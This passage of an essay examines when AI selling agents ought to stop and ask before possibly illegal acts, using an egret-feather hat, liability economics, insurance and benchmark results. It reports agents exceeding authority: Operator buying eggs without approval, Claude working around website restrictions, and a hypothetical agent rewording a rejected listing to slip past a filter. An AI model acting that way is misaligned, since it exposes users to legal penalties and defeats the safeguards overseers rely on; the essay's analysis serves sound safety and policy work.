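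Shavell discusses several remedies, including minimum asset requirements, compulsory insurance and the threat of prison. Another is to hold a richer party liable for a risk it has some control over, as employers are held liable for their employees. Here that party would be the large developer, which could refuse to supply its model to selling agents that had no checks. This control is a better argument for holding developers liable than their wealth alone, since fining a company that could not have prevented the breach would encourage no precautions.

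### Who gets the benefit

These calculations assume that whoever decides whether the agent asks also pays the fine. But in the feather case, the developer decides and the niece pays. If a question saves her from a conviction, the developer gains nothing directly, and it may lose customers who find the questions annoying.

It could still gain if customers preferred agents that ask. With the numbers above, the niece faces $300 in expected fines on the 20 doubtful items. Asking would cost $20 and reduce the expected fines to $150, so she should be willing to pay up to $130 more for an agent that asks. Shavell shows that if customers can see how risky each firm's product is, firms take proper care even without liability. But if customers know only the average risk, no firm can charge more for being safer, so without liability none of them takes care.

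The niece does not even know that selling feathers can be an offence, so an agent that asks about them will seem fussy to her. She would not pay extra for a promise to reimburse her fines either, because people who underestimate a risk think cover against it is overpriced. A house-clearance firm is better placed to bargain, since it sells every day and can compare agents. For ordinary users, Shavell's analysis supports making the developer liable, because the developer can estimate a risk that its customers do not know about.

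Reputation gives developers more reason to prevent mistakes that users notice. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his approval, despite a safeguard that was supposed to require permission for purchases. The reporter noticed and wrote about it, which gave OpenAI a reason to fix the safeguard. A seller whose agent lists egret feathers will probably never find out that anything went wrong. Bad publicity therefore gives developers more reason to make agents ask before spending money than before doing something illegal.

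### Moving the blame to the person who approves

A liable developer might value questions for a worse reason, which is that they could shift liability to the user. If the law made the developer pay the fine unless the user had approved the listing, asking about the plumed hat would save it the full expected fine of $15, even if users approved everything. If the niece clicked "yes" without understanding the question, the feathers would still be for sale, and the $15 of risk would move from the developer to her.

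The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for an automated system as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A legislature could keep the developer liable even after the niece approved the listing, unless the agent's question included the facts she needed and she had a realistic chance to refuse.

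Questions also create evidence. A user who goes ahead after a clear warning may face a more serious charge, which can cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose the sanction doubles to $30,000 for sellers who approve an illegal listing after a warning, and half of them do. The expected sanction is then $15,000 whether or not the agent asks, but sellers who heed the warning avoid the fine and those who ignore it face twice as much. That may be fair if the second group understood the warning, but not if they had been asked so many questions that they were approving them without paying attention.

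Developers and marketplaces also have reason to worry about these records. eBay received 19,611 subpoenas, warrants and other requests for user records from law enforcement agencies in 2025, according to its *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026). A developer's lawyers might prefer the agent to ask, "Please confirm that this item complies with local law", because that message doesn't reveal what the agent saw in the photograph.

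*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports a similar problem in cybersecurity, where lawyers overseeing breach investigations sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the information turns up in a lawsuit. A due diligence defence would partly counteract this reluctance, because a developer with no records would struggle to prove that its agent had asked a sensible question.

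### What a developer might do instead

A liable developer would compare asking with its other options, the closest of which is automatic legal research. Suppose a search costs five cents and stops 40% of illegal listings. Using the first set of numbers, a search is worth 12 cents even when only one listing in a thousand is illegal, so searching is worthwhile in some cases where asking is not. Among plumed hats, searching would reduce the share of listings that are illegal from 5% to about 3%, still well above the break-even point for asking. The developer would therefore do best to search every time and ask about any listings that remained doubtful.

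The developer could also block whole categories. Suppose it earns $2 per listing. Refusing every plumed hat would avoid the entire $15 expected fine but lose the $2 fee, for a net gain of $13. Asking under strict liability gives a net gain of only $6.50, so the developer would prefer to block. But 19 of every 20 sellers would lose a lawful sale, and the developer would not count their losses unless they took their business elsewhere. A due diligence defence raises the net gain from asking to $12.50, nearly as much as from blocking. This smaller gap may be the defence's main benefit to lawful sellers.

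Marketplaces already rely heavily on blocking. eBay says that in 2025 it blocked or removed 1.8 million listings under its wildlife policies, and that it stopped 98.2% of all prohibited listings before they appeared. Stopping a listing before it appears protects the seller well under the bird Act, since a listing that no buyer can see is hardly an offer for sale. But the percentage can include only listings that eBay eventually identified as prohibited. If neither its software nor its users recognise egret plumes, the hat counts as an ordinary listing.

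Industry totals have the same weakness. The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild* (2025) says its members had blocked 63.3 million prohibited listings and suspected sellers since 2018, up from 24.1 million a year earlier. It gives much of the credit to new AI detection by companies such as Alibaba and Meta. Mongabay's *Facebook is a hub for illegal wildlife trade* (2026) objects that the coalition does not say where the listings were posted, and quotes a critic who reported plainly illegal items to Facebook and received automated replies defending them. A rising total may mean better detection, more illegal trade or both.

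Many of these sellers may resemble the niece. In Mongabay's *In wildlife traffickers, the internet finds a cancel target everyone agrees on* (2021), an official of the International Fund for Animal Welfare says that a seller may have inherited ivory from a grandmother. A block stops such a person from committing an offence without anyone having to decide whether she deserves punishment.

Terms of service take even less effort. Amazon's *Animals & Animal-Related Products*, a policy for American sellers, prohibits anything that the Migratory Bird Treaty Act bans from sale, and makes sellers liable for any penalties. But it does not list the birds, so a seller has to know the Act to understand the rule. eBay's *Animal products policy* likewise leaves sellers to check whether they need a permit. Such terms do little to prevent breaches by people who have not read them, although an agent could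 read them quickly.

Courts may not always let a company rely on such terms. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves. That case concerned Google's own statements, so it does not settle whether a developer could leave its users to check wildlife law. The argument that users can check is even weaker when they bought the agent to avoid doing the work.

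Terms can also require a human to take part. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred automated access without eBay's permission, including "buy-for-me agents" and systems that try to place orders without human review, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents*. These examples concern buying, but the agreement bars automated access "for any purpose", as quoted in Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, so the niece's agent would probably need permission to list the hat.

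A marketplace's penalties may encourage more caution than the criminal law because they are more likely. Suppose an illegal listing has a 50% chance of leading to a suspension that costs the seller $100. With the other numbers unchanged, asking about the plumed hat is worth $1.25, enough to cover its cost. Asking was worth less than four cents at the realistic chance of a federal conviction. eBay suspended more than 55,000 accounts in 2025 for prohibited items and intellectual property violations, though it did not say how many were for wildlife.

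Regional limits help when the law depends on where the buyer lives. Amazon's policy bars sellers from shipping python or kangaroo products to California. It also bars new fur but allows used fur, so the niece could send her aunt's mink coat there. She could not sell the egret hat anywhere in the country, however old it was. An agent that learned from the fur rule that age makes a product lawful would get the feather rule wrong, so an agent with a list of regional limits still needs to read each rule.

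Finally, a developer can withdraw from the market. Schneier thinks liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. It would be bad to lose a house-clearance agent whose mistakes were mostly harmless but carried $15,000 fines. A penalty that far exceeds the harm, even after allowing for the chance of detection, can drive out useful services as well as careless ones.

### Whether insurers would reward asking

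If an insurer paid a developer's penalties, the developer would gain from making its agent ask only if asking lowered the premium.

Cyber insurance mostly failed to reward firms for better security, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Firms did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. When ransomware surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Their long questionnaires often missed how a customer had set up a safeguard. Most premiums therefore depended on a firm's revenue or industry, and a firm that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers did require some common controls, but they often lacked good evidence about which ones worked.

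*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on which controls to require, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* also credits the insurance market with making that control standard. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says he finished the research before joining it. Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about the market's first two decades, and Trout gives some reason to expect better. But many other organisations were recommending multi-factor authentication at the same time, so its spread is weak evidence of what insurers achieved.

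Trout also argues that crude premiums are useful because they rise as a firm does more business. In Shavell's terms, they discourage excessive activity even if they do not reward care. They might lead an agent to list fewer items, but not to ask more often about the ones it lists. Trout's better argument is that insurers can test AI systems cheaply. An insurer could show an agent photographs of old hats and see when it asked, without waiting years for claims. But it would have little reason to test for feathers if officials hardly ever fined anyone for selling them.

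Insurers are still deciding how much AI risk to accept. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced optional clauses that exclude cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. The clauses would make little difference in the hat's case, because the listing causes neither injury nor damage.

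Cyber policies may not help either. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most insurers are clarifying how these policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. But the policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, and an agent can cause a loss while using access that its user deliberately gave it, as the niece did with her marketplace account. Some insurers may not cover a costly decision by an agent that was working as designed. Specialist insurers sell cover for AI systems that perform badly or produce false information, but that cover might still exclude fines.

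Wider no-fault liability could also make insurance more expensive overall. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld argues that people would pay twice for cover against the same injuries, through their own health insurance and through higher prices for AI products. This is a weak objection to regulatory fines, which do not compensate anyone.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer would control when an agent had to stop and would also pay for its mistakes, so it would have a direct financial reason to decide well when to stop it. But if its policies did not cover fines, it would have no more reason than the developer to stop the hat from going on sale.

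## Can agents tell when to ask, and do people answer well?

An agent that knows the Migratory Bird Treaty Act could still list the hat if it doesn't notice, while writing an ordinary listing, that some law might apply to the plumes, and stop. Liability can give developers a reason to build agents that do this, but only experiments can show whether agents can. Researchers have started running such experiments on copyright and European law, but have not yet tested feather sales.

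### Tests on European law and copyright

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on office tasks that could be carried out legally or illegally. The researchers wrote 60 requests about data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct, and reworded them to make 600. None of the requests asked for anything illegal. The models acted by calling software tools, and the researchers checked what each model entered against a list of inputs that EU law forbids. They ran every request ten times. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55% of runs, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, in 38%.

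Ignorance of the law does not seem to explain much of this. When the researchers put the text of the relevant EU legislation into Gemini's instructions and told it to comply, its score hardly changed. They tested only one model and the margin of error was wide, so they could have missed a modest benefit. But a developer should not assume that pasting the bird Act into an agent's instructions would prevent the hat from being offered for sale.

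A much simpler instruction had a larger effect in a test of copyright compliance published in July 2026. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested eleven models by having them choose from 200 photographs for a company's web page, merchandise or investor presentation. Half the photographs came from the U.S. National Park Service and were free to use, and half came from a commercial picture library. The researchers paired photographs that looked alike, so a model could reliably tell them apart only by opening the copyright notice attached to each file. Copyright is a fair substitute for a strict liability offence here, because in American civil law a person can infringe it without knowing that the work was protected.

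The researchers varied the instructions and gave the same jobs to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often each group used at least one protected picture. The ranges cover the different models and the three kinds of job.

| Instruction | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Open-weight models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
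| Respect copyright | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
| Hurry | 40–48% | 48–55% | 33–39% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

Without a reminder, the weakest models did no better than someone picking a single picture at random, who would infringe half the time. A reminder cut every model's infringement rate by at least half. The models could therefore read a copyright notice and act on it, but often didn't look. Hui and colleagues reviewed the records of 100 infringing runs and found that the agent had never opened the notice in about 45.

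In about 25 more runs, the agent opened the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it had lost track of which pictures it had checked and sometimes because it reasoned that a file in the project folder must already have a licence. The niece's agent could make the same mistake about a hat her aunt had owned openly for decades. In about ten runs, the agent recognised the problem and put the user's wishes first.

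In the last row of the table, the commercial models infringed less often when users told them not to worry about licences than when nobody mentioned the subject. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may prompt these models to comply. If so, a reminder works largely by mentioning the right area of law, and the niece won't know to mention wildlife law if she has never heard of the ban. She could tell her agent to obey all laws, but the researchers did not test an instruction that general.

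The newest model in the test came out in December 2025, and today's best agents may well do better. But progress among the tested models was slow. When copyright was not mentioned, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, infringed in about 44% of runs, and GPT-5.2, released 19 months later, infringed in about 40%. GPT-5.2 was far better at office work in general, so being good at a job does not seem to give an agent the habit of checking whether the job is legal.

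### Neither test measured asking

In the copyright test, an agent could inspect files and submit a picture, but it had no tool for asking the user a question. In the European test, the researchers discarded any run in which the model did not call the required tool. This would have excluded runs in which the model stopped to ask, as well as those in which it refused or misunderstood the task. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs included the required call. Lichkovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rewording of the requests, but in some of the discarded runs the model may have been sensibly cautious.

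Developers train models to do well on tests, so it matters how those tests score asking. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose announcing a confidence level, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 99%, a model loses 99 points for a wrong answer, so it should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

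The same scoring would suit a test of listings. An agent would earn one point for each lawful listing, nothing for a question and minus 99 for an illegal listing. It would do best to ask whenever it thought the chance of illegality was above 1%. A developer worried about asking users too many questions could choose a lower t.

Tests in other fields suggest that agents are not yet good judges of when to ask. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues, in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), removed details from programming tasks and let agents question a simulated user. The answers helped a great deal, but the agents had trouble telling which tasks were missing details. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex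 tasks as on the simplest. That pattern is sensible in programming, but a task as simple as selling a hat can break a law, and an agent that asks more when the work is hard would be unlikely to ask about it.

### Doubt about a rule the agent has not thought of

An agent can ask when it is unsure, but to ask about the right cases it must be calibrated and also able to tell risky cases from safe ones. An agent is calibrated if the things it considers 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 listings, ten of which are illegal, and puts the chance that each one is lawful at 99%. It is perfectly calibrated, but every listing has the same score, so the scores do not help it choose which ones to ask about. To give the ten illegal listings lower scores, it must connect something in their photographs with a legal risk.

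Researchers have found ways to detect uncertainty that a model does not express. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that puts the same question to a model several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. Answers that vary widely are probably guesses. The method does not catch errors that the model repeats every time.

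If the agent wrote the hat's listing ten times, it would probably describe an Edwardian hat in similar terms each time, with no sign of doubt. If a developer's software asked it ten times whether these feathers could legally be sold in the United States, the answers might disagree, or they might all be a correct "no". The method could work well once someone had asked the legal question, but the hard part was deciding to ask it.

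A statistical guarantee has the same difficulty. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues had a language model score a robot's possible next actions. If the robot was told to put "the bowl" in a microwave and could see a metal bowl and a plastic one, both actions might score above a threshold, and the robot would ask. They set the threshold using sample tasks with known answers, so that the right action would score above it in a chosen share of tasks, such as 85%.

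This guarantee is an average over tasks like those in the sample. If egret hats made up one listing in 100,000, a selling agent with a similar 99% guarantee could get every egret hat wrong and still meet the guarantee.

Training may also make agents less inclined to ask. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare an AI agent's vague instructions with the implied authority of a human agent, who may do whatever he reasonably understands the job to require. They note that training makes models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request, but that a model may still exceed its authority if it does not understand the consequences of its actions. An agent told to sell everything could correctly infer that the niece wanted the hat sold, but it should not treat that as permission, because a client's authority never overrides the law.

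### Fixed points at which to stop

A developer can also make an agent stop at fixed points, whether or not it is uncertain. The table compares four such triggers with the model's own uncertainty.

| Trigger | Would the agent stop before listing the hat? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product category, such as animal parts | Yes, if it sees that the plumes are real feathers | Someone has to think of the category |
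| First transaction of its kind | It depends on what counts as a kind | A private seller's sales are nearly all firsts |
| Cross-border shipment | Not if the listing is for American buyers | The offence is complete before anything is shipped |
| Irreversible step | No, because the seller can take the listing down | Taking it down does not undo the offence |
| The model's own uncertainty | Only if it considers the legal question | It may be confident and wrong |

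The category trigger is clearly the best of these for the hat, because the developer only needs to know that the law often regulates things made from animals, not that the egret ban exists. Governments use the same approach, as when travellers declare on the American customs form whether they are carrying animal or wildlife products. They can answer correctly without knowing any wildlife law, and an officer decides how the law applies.

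The first-transaction trigger is hard to define because someone must decide what counts as a new kind of transaction. If each type of object is its own kind, the niece's agent would stop at the lamp, the teapot and almost everything else in the house. If all clothing is one kind, the agent might ask about a cardigan and then list the hat without asking. Developers could count first transactions across all users instead of for each user, which would be useful when an agent enters a new country or line of goods. But a popular agent might handle its first feathered hat in its first week, and the trigger would not apply to the thousands that followed.

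The cross-border and irreversible-step triggers do not flag the hat, but they are useful for other risks, such as sending a carved tusk abroad or transferring a large sum.

A list of categories will have gaps. The developer could start with customs forms, marketplaces' lists of prohibited goods and the headings of regulatory codes. The category "toys", for example, would cover the unlabelled marble. Specialists could then check a random sample of listings for missing categories, but this works badly for rare goods. If a type of item makes up one listing in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has only about an 18% chance of including one. The developer would do better to sample heavily among unusual items than to enlarge the random sample.

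Categories and uncertainty work best when the agent uses categories first. The plumes would prompt it to look up the law on feathers. Its uncertainty would then be about a specific legal question, and researchers know how to measure that kind of uncertainty.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision of 29 October 2026, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The feather case is one of those situations.

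*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one and finds that the rules no user or business customer can override now put more emphasis on preventing a model from "violating applicable laws". The model should check with the user when it expects that she might not stand by her request on reflection, and should seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. It should not get round a prohibition indirectly or by delegating the task. However, users can now override the rule on controlling side effects. A dealer who found the agent's caution tiresome might do so, though the niece would have no reason to.

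These rules would serve her well if her agent recognised the problem, but less well if it did not. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and be truthful about their uncertainty. An agent that has never connected hats with wildlife law will not foresee the legal consequences and will have no uncertainty to report.

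The previous version also named a different beneficiary. One of the goals in OpenAI (2025) was to protect the company itself from legal and reputational harm. A charge against the niece would do the company little harm of either kind.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should behave like a highly ethical and competent professional, who follows the relevant laws and procedures and stays within what the client has authorised. Because waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues with something else, or making choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

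That advice is reasonable for most work, but not for the hat. An agent following it could post the listing, because a listing is easy to withdraw, and mention the feathers to the niece later. To handle strict liability offences, the advice would need an exception for acts that are illegal as soon as they happen. The agent would also lose almost nothing by setting the hat aside until the niece answers, because it could list the other 399 items in the meantime.

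Written rules only describe what a company wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Agents that meet a restriction

An agent may notice a barrier and still not stop. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier that year.

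The company found these cases in a review that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). It cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents. It also acknowledged that its training in good behaviour was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer, which a selling agent uses.

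A company that looks for failures will find unusual ones, and the report gives no rate at which Claude behaved this way in ordinary use. But the behaviour matters for the hat listing because marketplaces rely on restrictions. Suppose a marketplace rejects the listing because it contains the word "egret". A careful person would wonder why, but an agent that treats the rejection as an obstacle might change the description to "antique plumed hat" and try again. The second listing would be as illegal as the first, and a prosecutor could present the change of wording as an attempt to hide the egret feathers.

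A rejection is therefore one of the best triggers for asking the user. The agent needs no legal knowledge to recognise it, and it comes from a company that has some reason to know the rules. A developer could require its agent to report every rejection on legal or policy grounds to the user before trying again. This would be easy to test by setting up a mock marketplace that rejects certain goods and counting how often the agent rewords the listing.

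### How often people approve

The value of asking also depends on how often the person asked would stop an illegal listing. The best figures on agents' requests for permission come from programmers using Claude Code, which by default asks before it changes files or runs most commands. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests.

A 93% approval rate does not show that users are careless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and users approve 93%, the 70 they reject might include all the harmful ones or none. To learn whether approval works, a developer would have to plant harmful requests and count how many of them users reject.

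In Anthropic's February report, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. A programmer can do that because he understands the code and will notice when it breaks. The niece might watch her agent closely and still not notice anything wrong with the hat.

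Anthropic responded to routine approval by offering a mode in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews risky actions. In the company's own test, this reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It may still do better than a person who approves nearly everything, but nobody can tell without knowing how many of those cases users would have missed.

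Psychologists have studied the wider problem for decades as automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it. Linda Skitka and colleagues, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that usually pointed out important events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it missed, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events. A seller who expects her agent to raise legal problems may likewise pay less attention to them than one who writes her own listings.

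Expertise only partly protects people from bad AI suggestions, even on questions within their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

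Too many warnings cause a different problem. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient, but a doctor who overrides alerts all day can easily override an important one.

The design of a warning can make a large difference to whether people heed it. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to millions of browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. Firefox required more clicks to proceed, but the browsers also had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap. An agent could similarly make "keep this item" the easy choice and require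 the niece to type a reason for selling it.

The results for people in the copyright test are somewhat encouraging. Once told to respect copyright, they almost never chose a protected picture, and they did better than every model. But the groups were small. If each of the 176 people took part in only one of the twelve conditions, each condition had about 15 people, and the 7% was probably one person. The participants also chose the pictures themselves and could open a notice that gave the answer, whereas the niece would be reviewing an agent's decision about a hat that has no notice.

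### Who could answer the question about the hat

The niece knows less about feathers than her agent does, so asking her whether the hat is legal to sell would not help much. She might say yes because her aunt wore the hat to church for years, and her answer could look like confirmation. If the agent already knew the sale was illegal, it could leave the hat off the list and explain why.

She is the right person to ask about facts that only she can know, such as when and where her aunt bought the carved tusk and whether there are any papers. The agent would then apply the law to her answers and, if they were not good enough, would not offer the tusk for sale.

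Other people could answer the questions about the hat. A dealer in antique costume or a museum ornithologist could probably recognise egret plumes. The Fish and Wildlife Service runs a forensic laboratory that identifies species from feathers, though it could not examine every hat. An expert needs to answer the legal question only once, because the developer can reuse the answer.

Escalation should therefore often go to someone other than the user. If the agent could not tell egret feathers from ostrich feathers, it could send the photograph to a reviewer who could, and hold the listing until she replied. The reviewer would cost $5 a photograph, compared with the $1 of the niece's time assumed earlier, but might stop nearly all the illegal listings instead of half or none. The developer could also use the reviewer's answers to train the agent to ask less often. The agent would message the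 niece about the hat only when it had something useful to tell her, which would make her more likely to read the message.
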